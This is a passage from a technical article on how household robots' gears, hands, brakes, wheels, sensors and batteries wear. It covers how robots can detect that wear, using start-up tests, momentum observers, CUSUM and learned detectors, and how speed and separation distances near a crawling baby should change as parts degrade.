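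The owner may notice backlash because the arm rattles or misses its target, but overload may break a gear without warning. *BiPathCPG* (2026) ran a new gearbox and a conventional one for 12 hours at a peak torque of about 8 N·m and found negligible wear. At about 28 N·m, a gear stripped after 45 minutes in the new design and 37 minutes in the conventional one. A robot that regularly lifts heavy pans may therefore wear out much sooner than its hours of use suggest.

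Impacts also weaken gears. *MOBIUS* (2025) estimated a life of about 280,000 load cycles for the gears of a small walking robot, or 78 hours at one cycle a second. When a gear strips, a brake on the motor side will hold the motor still but let the arm fall.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, point out that a joint with a weakened actuator often keeps moving, but with less torque or a slower response. Their controller estimates the strength of each joint and shifts work to the healthier ones. In simulation, this raised a weakened arm's success rate at opening cabinet drawers from 60% to 73%. Shifting the work may also hide the wear from the owner, unless the robot reports its estimates.

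Robot hands and wrists are compact and heavily used. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the forearm was the robot's most common point of hardware failure at the factory. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model and removed the moving cables.

A manager at the warehouse robot company Geek+ said in 彭 (2026), *人形机器人的寿命短板*, that leading robot hands last only 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. That is about a month in a warehouse, at 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. A home robot making 200 grasps a day would take about four years to reach 300,000. Another company told 彭 that some hands broke after about 50 lifts of roughly 5 kg. The hands' manufacturer called this an isolated case and cited tests of up to a million cycles under load.

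Some robot hands use cables, called tendons, to pull the fingers closed. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports more than 400,000 cycles between fully open and fully closed, over about 90 hours, without a cable failing. That test probably strains the cables less than lifting pans would. If a weak gripper drops a 1 kg saucepan from a worktop 0.9 m high, the pan hits the floor with about 9 joules of kinetic energy, almost twice that of the whole robot at cruising speed.

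### Brakes, wheels and batteries

Wheel brakes lose grip as their pads wear down or pick up oil. Arm brakes usually have a spring that clamps the joint and an electromagnet that releases it, so they engage when the power fails. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015) recommends this kind of brake to keep a stationary robot in place. A weak spring or a worn pad stops the brake from holding the arm, and people may not notice for months because the motors hold the arm up in normal use.

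Rubber wheels harden and wear smooth. The example robot needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.1 to brake at 1.0 m/s², so the lost grip matters mainly on wet or dusty floors. Wear also makes the wheels smaller. If they lose 3% of their diameter, the robot travels about 15 cm less than it counts over 5 m, unless its cameras correct the error.

Batteries lose capacity with age, and their voltage sags more when the motors draw a heavy current. In a survey by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, 14% of Eufy robot vacuums had batteries that died, though the brand still earned a near-top rating for predicted reliability. *ALFRED* (2026) describes an outdoor robot that needed a new battery partway through a year of monthly forest surveys.

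A robot whose battery runs out on the carpet is fairly harmless if its arm brake holds. A sudden voltage drop is worse, because the computer may restart while the arm is moving. Damaged lithium cells can also catch fire, so fire needs its own entry in the analysis.

The table lists these parts. Its judgments about which failures are silent assume no special monitoring. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) sorts many of the same failures into sudden and gradual ones for a simulator of household robots.

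| Part | Type of wear | Onset | Effect on detection, stopping or force | Silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dust, grease, scratches | Gradual | Misses people | Usually |
| Depth camera | Lenses shift | Gradual, or sudden after a knock | Misjudges distance | Usually |
| Cliff sensor | Dirt reflects the beam | Gradual | Misses stairs | Until it falls |
| Bumper, touch sensor | Jammed switch, cracked wiring | Either | Contact does not stop the robot | Yes |
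| Force or torque sensor | Heat, overload | Either | Robot pushes too hard | Yes |
| Joint encoder | Dirt, slipped disc or magnet | Either | Arm is out of position | Sometimes |
| Gears | Worn teeth | Gradual | Arm moves less precisely | Sometimes |
| Gears | Stripped teeth | Sudden | Arm may fall | No |
| Tendons | Fraying, then snapping | Gradual, then sudden | Grip fails | Until they snap |
| Brakes | Worn pads, weak springs | Gradual | Longer stops, arm may fall | Yes |
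| Wheels | Smooth or smaller tyres | Gradual | Longer stops on wet floors, position errors | Usually |
| Gripper | Weak or jammed fingers | Either | Drops objects or traps a hand | Rarely |
| Battery | Lost capacity, sagging voltage | Gradual, then sudden | Power fails during a movement | Rarely |

### When two mild faults combine

FMEA normally considers one fault at a time, so it can miss two mild faults that are dangerous together. Suppose the example robot begins to stop when it measures a gap of 45 cm to a motionless baby. Assume that a dusty camera causes all of the worn robot's extra position error and reaction time, and that a weak brake reduces only its braking. In the worst case, the true gap is 45 cm minus the full position error.

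| Condition | Position error | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New robot | 5 cm | 10 cm | 12.5 cm | Stops 17.5 cm away |
| Dusty camera | 15 cm | 15 cm | 12.5 cm | Stops 2.5 cm away |
| Weak brake | 5 cm | 10 cm | 21 cm | Stops 9 cm away |
| Both faults | 15 cm | 15 cm | 21 cm | Hits the baby |

With both faults, the robot has only 15 cm left to brake. It hits the baby at √(0.5² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.26 m/s, more than twice the cautious limit of 0.1 m/s near a small child. A technician who tested the camera and the brake separately might have passed both.

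The two faults may also occur together more often than by chance. If 10% of robots have a dusty camera and 10% have a weak brake, only 1% would have both if the faults were independent. But a house full of dust and pet hair is bad for both parts. If half the robots with dusty cameras also had weak brakes, 5% of all robots would have both faults.

Fault tree analysis suits this problem better because it starts from the injury and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which is about a robot that works close to patients, cites work on both methods.

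### Ranking by danger instead of lost performance

Engineers often score an FMEA entry by multiplying its likelihood, severity and how hard it is to notice, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores below are invented for the example robot in a two-storey home with a crawling baby. The danger score is the product of the first three columns. The performance score is likelihood times lost chores. It leaves out how hard the fault is to notice, because a dead battery stops the chores even when everyone notices it.

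| Fault | Likelihood | Hard to notice | Harm to baby | Lost chores | Danger | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty camera | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 336 | 30 |
| Jammed bumper | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 288 | 4 |
| Force sensor reads low | 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 252 | 8 |
| Weak brake | 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 243 | 3 |
| Cliff sensor misses stairs | 3 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 240 | 9 |
| Weak gripper | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 90 | 48 |
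| Worn wheels | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 75 | 10 |
| Stripped gear | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 24 |
| Slipped encoder | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 70 | 14 |
| Dead battery | 7 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 63 |

Of the parts that wear out, the battery reduces performance the most but endangers bystanders the least. A jammed bumper or a weak brake has almost no effect on the chores a robot completes, so an owner who judges the robot by its work has little reason to get either repaired. Complaints also reflect lost performance more than danger. BGR's *The 10 Most Reliable Vacuum Cleaner Brands According To Consumer Reports* lists tangled hair, which is mostly a nuisance, as the top problem with robot vacuums.

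The order of the first five faults means little. Raising the likelihood of a bad cliff sensor from 3 to 5 would move it from fifth place to first, and in a bungalow the fault might drop off the list. Multiplying the scores can also rank a rare but deadly fault below a common, milder one. Designers should therefore deal with every fault that could kill or seriously injure someone, whatever its overall score.

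### Missing records from homes

The likelihood scores are the weakest part of the ranking, because long-term records of how robots wear in homes are scarce. Nguyen and colleagues call the shortage of real-world data on service robots a major obstacle to studying the consequences of failures. The latest Consumer Reports survey covers 165,569 vacuum cleaners of all types, bought between 2016 and 2026. Owners can report a dead battery, but they are unlikely to know that a bumper has stopped working.

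*Introducing M* (2026) reports one motor failure in ten home deployments of a small social robot. If each deployment lasted a week, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about one every eight years to one every two weeks. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) warns that long deployments reveal reliability problems and maintenance burdens that short trials rarely expose.

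Two studies of robots in other settings differ on how often hardware causes faults. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) followed 96 robots and traced 9 of 30 fault incidents to hardware and most of the rest to computers or networks. In *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026), hardware caused 11 of 20 failures, and minor hardware errors became more common after about five and a half hours of continuous running. Both studies counted interruptions to the robots' work, so they don't show how often a worn part put someone in danger.

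Makers could collect some of the missing data when owners send robots in for a new battery. A technician could also measure the brakes, bumper and force sensors, even if the owner had noticed nothing else wrong.

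## Detecting wear while the robot is in use

Years can pass between technician visits, so the robot has to check itself for wear. It can test its parts at start-up, compare its sensors' readings with each other, compare its motion with a model of a healthy robot, or use software that has learned what healthy motion looks like.

### Start-up tests

In a start-up test, the robot does something with a known result and checks for that result. To test an arm brake, the example robot can close the brake, push against it with the motor and read the joint encoder. If the joint turns, the brake is slipping. The robot can also drive slowly into its charging dock to check that the bumper switch responds, and look at a printed pattern on the dock to check whether the camera image has lost contrast.

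A robot can detect that a force sensor reads 20% low by weighing a known object, but not by resetting the sensor's zero. For example, turning a 1 kg gripper upside down should change the wrist sensor's reading by 2 × 9.8 = 19.6 N. A sensor that reads 20% low would show a change of only 15.7 N.

These tests can't find a fault that begins after they finish. They also involve moving the arm, so the robot should run them on its dock when nobody is within reach.

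### Comparing sensors

Two sensors that measure the same thing should agree. If the example robot's wheels have worn by 3%, its wheel sensors record 5 m of travel while its camera measures 4.85 m. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be worn wheels, a wet floor or a shifted lens. A third sensor may help identify which.

Some robots make this comparison continuously and rely less on whichever sensor seems worse. The robot in *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) estimates its position with a camera and a LiDAR (a laser rangefinder). When the researchers blocked the front and back of the LiDAR, the software cut the LiDAR's weight in one direction to 60%. When they covered it completely with cardboard, the LiDAR's weight fell to 10% and the camera's rose to 90%. *AIMS* (2026) describes a related check, in which a four-legged robot predicts its position from an inertial sensor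 and compares the prediction with the LiDAR's result.

Giving less weight to a sensor's readings keeps a robot working when something briefly blocks the sensor, but it can also hide a lasting fault from the owner. The software should therefore report a sensor whose weight stays low for days.

### Residuals and the momentum observer

A residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the healthy robot predicts. For example, the model predicts the example robot will stop within 22.5 cm from cruising speed. If the robot takes 36 cm, the residual is 13.5 cm. The robot can therefore test its brakes during every ordinary stop.

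Whether a robot detects wear can depend on which signal it monitors. In *Harmonic Drive Gear Failures in Industrial Robots Applications*, Raviola, De Martin and colleagues (2021) point out that worn bearings increase friction in a joint, and the controller compensates with slightly more motor current. The arm still follows its path, so the position residual stays close to zero even as the current residual grows.

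A momentum observer uses this idea to estimate unexpected torque at a joint. For a single joint, the momentum p is the joint's inertia times its speed of rotation. Momentum changes at a rate equal to the total torque:

dp/dt = τ_motor − τ_gravity + τ_unexpected.

The robot knows the torque it commanded, calculates gravity from the arm's position and measures the speed. It could then find the unexpected torque from the joint's acceleration, but calculating acceleration from a noisy speed signal makes the noise much worse. The observer avoids this by keeping a running prediction of the momentum, p̂:

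dp̂/dt = τ_motor − τ_gravity + r, where r = K(p − p̂).

If the joint moves more slowly than predicted, r becomes negative and lowers the prediction. Combining the equations gives dr/dt = K(τ_unexpected − r), so r settles at the unexpected torque.

*Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (Chen, Pan and Toker, 2026) gives the full version for a seven-joint arm, in which the joints also affect each other. The paper sets K to 10 per second, so r reflects 63% of a sudden change after 0.1 s and 95% after 0.3 s. A larger K makes the observer faster but lets more noise through.

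Suppose the example robot's shoulder has an inertia of 1 kg·m² and its motor supplies 20 N·m, 12 N·m of which counteracts gravity. The remaining 8 N·m should bring the joint from rest to 0.8 radians per second in 0.1 s. If the encoder measures only 0.3 radians per second, an average of 5 N·m is unaccounted for. A child pushing back with 7 N at the end of the 0.7 m arm would cause this, but so would gears with 5 N·m more friction than the model assumes.

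### Telling a worn gear from a person

The observer estimates only the sum of friction, model errors and outside forces, so it can't separate these causes. Chen and colleagues moved a real arm and a simulated one around the same circle without touching anything. The observer worked well on the simulated arm, but on the real one it estimated forces that changed with the arm's posture.

They corrected the error with a small neural network, trained using a force sensor at the end of the arm. The correction reflects the friction at the time of training, so the network may need retraining as the gears wear. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) similarly warns about models fitted to a particular robot. Madsen's *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots* (2020) lists safety among the things that suffer when wear and temperature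 change how a joint behaves.

Timing is the most useful clue for telling a collision from wear, since a collision develops in a fraction of a second and wear takes weeks. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* describes a filter that removes slow changes from the residual, so that errors in the model don't trigger a collision alarm. But the filter could also remove the force of an older man gradually leaning on the arm, and it removes the signs of wear, so the robot needs to keep the unfiltered residual as well.

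Comparing joints can also help distinguish contact from wear, since a push on the forearm usually loads both the elbow and the shoulder, while worn elbow gears mainly affect the elbow's residual. However, *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out that even a contact in a plane has three unknowns (its position and two components of force). Two joints supply only two torque readings, so many contacts fit the same data.

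The robot hand in *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) detects contact from joint torque only when a finger has stalled and the unexpected torque is high. This rule suits a hand closing on a cup but would be a poor one for an arm near a baby, because the arm would already be pushing on her by the time it stalled.

A cautious designer would have the robot treat any sudden unexplained torque as contact with a person, since a needless stop delays it by only a few seconds. This gets harder as the joints wear, because rougher gears produce more unexplained torque in normal motion. Raising the detection threshold prevents constant stops but makes the robot miss gentle contacts.

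*CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting a threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms can make a detector miss real contact. Two robot arms without dedicated force sensors each pushed stacks of books 45 times, at 2 to 6 cm/s. On the low-cost ARX L5 arm, the researchers set the thresholds just high enough to avoid any false alarm in a set of contact-free motions. Two existing methods then detected none of the pushes, while the new method detected 74%. On the arm of a Unitree G1, the researchers allowed false alarms for up to 1% of the time during calibration. The existing methods detected 16% and 42% of the pushes, and the new one detected 82%.

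The new method gives less weight to joints whose readings vary more, which should help when one joint is worn. It detected at least 90% of pushes against stacks that took about 3.5 N to move on the ARX and 5.5 N on the G1. Both forces are well below the 15 N at which a designer might want an arm to stop near a baby. But on the G1 it also gave false alarms 0.9% to 1.4% of the time during new motions without contact, or about 60 to 100 seconds in two hours of movement. The researchers varied load and speed but not joint wear, so the results could be worse for an old arm.

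### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

If a joint's friction rises a little each week, no single reading looks alarming. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small residuals until chance is an unlikely explanation:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − k).

Here r_t is the latest residual and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S_t can't fall below zero, so a long healthy period does not delay a later alarm. The robot raises the alarm when S_t exceeds a chosen threshold.

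Suppose the example robot swings its empty arm through the same motion every Monday and measures how much the elbow's friction has risen since it was new. The allowance is 0.4 N·m and the threshold is 1.5 N·m.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra friction, r (N·m) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sum, S (N·m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

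The alarm comes in week 10. If the robot waited for a single reading above 1.5 N·m, the alarm would come about five weeks later at this rate. One odd reading of 1.2 N·m from a healthy joint would raise the sum to only 0.8, and two normal readings near zero would return it to zero.

The sum also shows roughly when the problem started. *Time Constant* (2024), which applied CUSUM to the opening times of a motorised valve, took the last zero before an alarm as the likely start of the change. In the table, that is week 5.

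A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *The Sequential Normal Scores Transformation* (2017) applied CUSUM to bearing tests after rescaling the readings to a standard deviation of about 1. With an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 7.267, a healthy bearing would trigger a false alarm about once every 500 readings on average. A lasting shift of one standard deviation would add an average of 0.75 per reading to the running sum and trigger the alarm after about 10 readings. With one test a day, the alarm would come about 10 days after the shift, and false alarms would occur roughly every 16 months.

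CUSUM works best when a healthy robot gives similar readings each time. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026) explains that factory robots switch abruptly between waiting, moving fast and holding loads, and that CUSUM can give a false alarm at every switch. A household robot's movements vary even more, so the example uses a fixed test motion.

Cold can increase friction in a robot's joints, which can be mistaken for wear. *On Modeling and Diagnosis of Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots* found that load and temperature affect friction about as much as wear does, and robots usually don't measure either at the joint. Emptying the gripper before a friction test removes the effect of load, and running the arm for a few minutes first would reduce the effect of temperature.

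### Estimating remaining useful life

Remaining useful life is the time until a part no longer does its job well enough. The simplest estimate extends the trend in a measurement until it reaches a chosen limit. In week 10, the example elbow has 1.0 N·m of extra friction. If the limit is 3.0 N·m and friction rises by 0.1 N·m a week, the joint has 20 weeks left. But if the true rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.125 N·m a week, the joint could have between 16 and 25 weeks left.

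Researchers often report the mean absolute error, the average size of the mistakes. Another common measure is the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes. If three predictions are wrong by 10, 10 and 40 hours, the mean absolute error is 20 hours and the root mean square error is about 24.5 hours.

Neither figure shows whether the predictions were early or late. An estimate 40 hours too short wastes some of the part's life, but one 40 hours too long may leave a failed brake in use around a child. A useful report would also give the share of predictions that were late and how late the worst one was.

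Good estimates of remaining life need records of parts that ran until they failed, which are rare. Raviola and colleagues note that industrial robots typically run for tens of thousands of hours between failures. In *Physics-Aided RUL Prediction of Pick-and-Place Robotic Arm Using Dynamic Simulation*, Kim, Park and colleagues instead simulated a joint with rising bearing friction and a misaligned shaft. In the most severe condition, with twice the original friction, their method estimated remaining life at about 40% of normal. This estimate is on a relative scale built without true failure times, so it can't be converted into hours or checked against a real breakdown.

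Some evidence suggests that gears show signs of wear before they fail. *Accelerated Life Test and Performance Degradation Test of Harmonic Drive* (2025) tested harmonic drives, compact gears with a flexible toothed ring that are common in robot arms. Their performance got worse before they broke and dropped sharply afterwards, so a straight line fitted to the early readings would not predict the drop.

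### Learned detectors

Some detectors learn from examples of faults. Engineers can produce thousands of labelled examples in simulation by weakening one joint at a time. The detector in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a short history of measurements, because a single reading can't always reveal a failed actuator. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a detector that identifies which of the 12 joints in a robot's legs is faulty. Its estimate closely followed the true fault in a test that introduced a new fault every second.

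Zhang and colleagues estimate joint strength from the last ten steps of motion. Their main results show how well the simulated robots performed their tasks, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the estimates were.

Other detectors learn only from healthy robots and flag anything unusual. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on an undamaged four-legged robot, the network should reconstruct healthy motion well and unfamiliar motion badly. The data came from 170 runs of a real robot, 70 of them without damage.

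For a missing left front leg, the detectors flagged 99.9% of the damaged samples and 15.6% of the undamaged ones. For a missing right front leg, they flagged 96.9% and 17.5%. A missing leg should be much easier to detect than a slightly worn gear. The damaged robot also used a three-legged gait, so the detectors may partly have been responding to the change of gait.

In *Fault Diagnosis of Harmonic Reducers Used in Industrial Collaborative Robots*, Ayankoso, Han and colleagues tested subtler damage on a laboratory rig. They broke a gear tooth, drilled a hole in a bearing and wore down the gear with grinding paste. Their best method classified every one-second segment of motor current correctly. Three deep learning models that used the raw current got more than 40% of the segments wrong. A weaker combination of methods mistook 25 of 117 broken-tooth segments for healthy ones.

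The perfect score doesn't show that the classifier can recognise the same damage in a different gear, because it was trained on the first two minutes of each run and tested on the last minute of the same runs. Motor current is still a promising signal for household robots, since the controller usually measures it already.

Factory records give a more realistic test of wear detection. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues studied 21 Renault robots for up to three years, during which five had confirmed mechanical failures. Their software recorded which combinations of three successive torque residuals occurred while a robot was healthy, then measured how often new combinations appeared. This simple measure tracked wear better overall than the neural networks they tried, but the ranking is uncertain because only five robots failed.

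| Study | Data | Detected | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 45 pushes by a G1 arm | 82% of contacts | 0.9–1.4% of contact-free time | Within 0.5 s |
| Stewart-Height and colleagues | 170 runs of a four-legged robot | 97–99.9% of damaged samples | 16–18% of undamaged samples | Under 2 minutes, offline |
| Ayankoso and colleagues | Damaged gears on a rig | 100% with the best method | 0% with the best method | Uses 1 s of data |
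| Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues | 21 factory robots, 5 failures | No detection rate reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't show which detector is best. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) notes that work on faults in robotic fastening seldom reports detection times or accuracy. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) examines detection delay, but for problems such as misaligned parts rather than wear.

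### Diagnostic coverage

A robot may have excellent checks for rare faults and none for common ones. Diagnostic coverage takes frequency into account because it is the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. The rates below are invented for the example robot.

| Part | Dangerous failures per million hours | Share detected | Detected failures per million hours |
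|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Wheel brake | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Force sensor | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Bumper | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 200 | | 150 |

The total coverage is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. The robot has no check for a jammed bumper, but this lowers the total only slightly because bumpers rarely fail in this example. A designer should therefore look at the coverage of each part as well as the total. If driving into the dock reveals 90% of bumper failures, total coverage rises to 84%.

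A laboratory detection rate differs from diagnostic coverage, which depends on how often each failure happens in use. Ayankoso and colleagues chose three kinds of damage and gave each the same amount of test data. For gradual wear, the designer must also decide when a part has failed. The example robot's brake, for instance, might count as failed once it slows the robot at less than 0.7 m/s². Diagnostic coverage also leaves out detection delay, so a check that takes a day could score as well as one that takes a millisecond.

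### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a joint develops one fault per 2,000 hours of use and the robot tests it every hour. The test catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of tests on a healthy joint. Over 2,000 hours, the test gives an average of 0.95 real alarms and 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 false ones. Only 32% of the alarms (0.95 ÷ 2.95) are real, despite the test's accuracy, because healthy hours vastly outnumber faulty ones.

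At two hours of use a day, this family would get about three alarms in almost three years, which may be tolerable. If the robot tested ten parts this way, it would give a false alarm about every seven weeks. If it tested one joint every minute with the same error rate, it would give 120 false alarms for each real fault. One detector in Stewart-Height and colleagues' paper wrongly flagged 15.6% of healthy samples. At that rate, 2,000 hourly tests would give about 312 false alarms.

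An owner who has paid for two pointless service visits may well ignore the next warning or look for a way to switch it off, so a detector with too many false alarms could be worse than its detection rate suggests. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the test then misses more faults. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 80%, 80% of alarms would be real, but the test would miss one fault in five instead of one in twenty.

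The robot could instead require two positive tests in a row. If the errors were independent, false alarms would almost disappear and the pair would still catch 90% of faults. But whatever caused a false result in the first test, such as a cold joint, may also cause one in the second. If half the false results repeated, only 47% of the confirmed alarms would be real. It is better to confirm a result with a different kind of test. For instance, if the robot seems to take too long to stop on the kitchen floor, it could test its brake on the dock.

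The threshold should also depend on what follows the alarm. Repeating a test or slowing down causes little disruption, so even a weak suspicion can justify it, but a service visit needs stronger evidence.

### How self-diagnosis fails

Recalibration can hide the drift it corrects. If a force sensor drifts by 0.5 N a day and the robot resets it to zero every morning, the sensor always appears nearly correct. After 60 days, the total correction is 30 N, which may mean the sensor is about to fail. The robot should store every correction and raise an alarm when the total grows too large. A reset can also create an error. If a cat is leaning on the gripper with a force of 5 N when the robot sets the sensor's zero, its readings will be 5 N too low for the rest of the day.

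Learned models can have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues found that if a model uses the most recent measurements to predict joint torque, its prediction may follow the effect of a contact, which shrinks the residual, so they left those measurements out. A model that updates itself every week could likewise treat a slowly worsening gear as normal.

Comparing two sensors can miss a fault when the same cause affects both. Two cameras behind the same greasy window may both show an empty room because the grease hides the baby. Two encoders can give matching wrong readings if they share a faulty power supply. The trials in *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* blocked one sensor at a time, so they show how a working sensor can take over but not what happens when both fail. Sensors that work in different ways, such as a camera and a bumper, are less likely to fail together.

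A detector trained only on new machines may treat harmless ageing as a fault. If the maker raises the threshold to stop these false alarms, the detector may miss real faults. Adding data from older robots helps only if someone has inspected those robots. Otherwise, the detector may learn to treat a weak brake as normal. New chores can cause similar problems. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues acknowledge that their reference for a healthy robot becomes obsolete when someone reprograms the robot for a different task, and a household robot might learn a new task with any software update.

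Some faults appear only under load. The example robot's shoulder brake must hold 12 N·m to support the empty arm. A 3 kg pan at the end of the 0.7 m arm adds about 21 N·m, so a brake that slips at 20 N·m passes a test with an empty gripper but lets the arm fall when it holds the pan. The robot can find this fault without lifting anything by closing the brake and pushing against it with at least 33 N·m of motor torque.

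## Setting speed and distance for worn sensors and brakes

A robot that has measured its own wear can compensate by driving more slowly and keeping further from people. The basic calculation adds up how far the robot and the person will each move before the robot stops. More elaborate methods correct the robot's commands many times a second, or use its past errors to estimate how wrong it may be now. None of these methods protects a baby the robot hasn't detected.

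### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before reaching a person who is moving towards it. In ISO/TS 15066 it applies to every person near the robot and to every moving part that could hurt them, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains. In a slightly simplified form, the distance is

S = v_p(T_r + T_b) + v_r T_r + v_r² ÷ 2a + Z.

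Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the reaction time, T_b is the braking time, a is the braking deceleration and Z is the position error. The table shows the result for the example robot at its cruising speed of 0.5 m/s and a baby crawling towards it at an assumed 0.5 m/s.

| Part of the gap | New robot | Worn robot |
|---|---|---|
| Baby's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 m | 0.5 × 1.13 = 0.57 m |
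| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.125 m | 0.21 m |
| Position error | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 0.63 m | 1.08 m |

The weak brake causes 25 cm of the 45 cm difference. The robot travels 8 cm farther while braking, and the baby crawls 17 cm in the extra third of a second the robot takes to stop. The slower reaction and the larger position error add 10 cm each.

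To stay safe at the original gap of 0.63 m, the worn robot must slow to about 0.24 m/s. From that speed, it brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds and travels 5 cm while braking.

These figures are based on a known braking strength. If tests on the dock show only that the brake slows the robot by between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s², the robot should assume 0.5, which raises the gap to 1.20 m. Using the average would leave too small a gap about half the time.

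The full formula also includes an intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Leaving it out of the table amounts to assuming that the robot measures the gap to the baby's nearest fingertip. If the robot measures to her chest and her hand is 20 cm closer to the robot, the designer has to add those 20 cm.

Keeping the correct distance only ensures that the robot is standing still when the baby reaches it. The baby can still crawl into it, so the robot also needs padding and contact limits.

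### Adult walking speeds and the people they leave out

Factory engineers usually take the person's speed from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place light curtains and other safeguards around machines. The current edition uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a moving arm or hand, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. ISO/TS 15066 also uses 1.6 m/s when the robot does not measure the person's speed. The next table applies several speeds to the example robot, including a dog's speed, which is also an assumption.

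| Who is approaching | Speed | Gap when new | Gap when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless person | 0 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.51 m |
| Crawling baby | 0.5 m/s | 0.63 m | 1.08 m |
| Walking child | 1.1 m/s | 1.05 m | 1.76 m |
| Walking adult | 1.6 m/s | 1.40 m | 2.32 m |
| Running dog | 5 m/s | 3.78 m | 6.18 m |

The worn robot needs a gap of 2.32 m from a walking adult, which is more than many hallways and kitchens allow. The gap it needs from the running dog is too big for any ordinary living room. The robot can't prevent every contact with a running animal by keeping its distance, so it has to move slowly enough that a collision does little harm.

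Robot arms often need smaller gaps because they stop faster. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a calculated gap of about 0.8 m for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s and an adult walking at 1.6 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.24 m for another arm that stops in a tenth of a second, not counting the intrusion distance or any error in locating the person. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, each extra tenth of a second before the robot stops adds 16 cm to the gap.

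For a crawling baby, assuming 1.6 m/s is cautious, since it gives a gap more than twice as large as the baby needs. It may be too low for a running toddler. The standard covers only safeguards that protect people aged 14 and over, and it excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO, 2024). But three-year-olds often run, and an older person who loses their balance may fall towards the robot faster than they can walk.

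ISO's draft revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, refers to an older edition of ISO 13855. According to a footnote in the draft, designers should consider whether that edition's figures suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers factory robots, excludes consumer products for domestic use (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

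The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a calculation for mobile machines when nobody knows which direction a person will come from. This change is more useful for homes, because a toddler could approach a moving robot from any direction.

### From a gap to a speed limit

A robot can solve the formula for the highest speed at which the current gap is still enough, so it does not have to stop every time someone comes within a fixed distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes this approach. The limits for the example robot and the crawling baby are as follows.

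| Measured gap | New robot | Worn robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m/s (cruising speed) | 0.46 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m/s (cruising speed) | 0.32 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.39 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.19 m/s | 0 m/s |

When the worn robot is 30 cm from the baby, it must not move towards her. She could cover 15 cm in the time the robot takes to react, and its position error could account for the other 15 cm. Slowing down can't reduce either amount, so only a better sensor or a faster reaction would let it work closer to her.

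The table also assumes that the baby keeps crawling at 0.5 m/s. If the robot measures her speed, it can raise its own speed limit while she sits still, but she may start crawling again at any moment. A cautious designer would therefore have the robot assume a speed of at least 0.5 m/s for any baby who is awake.

### Control barrier functions

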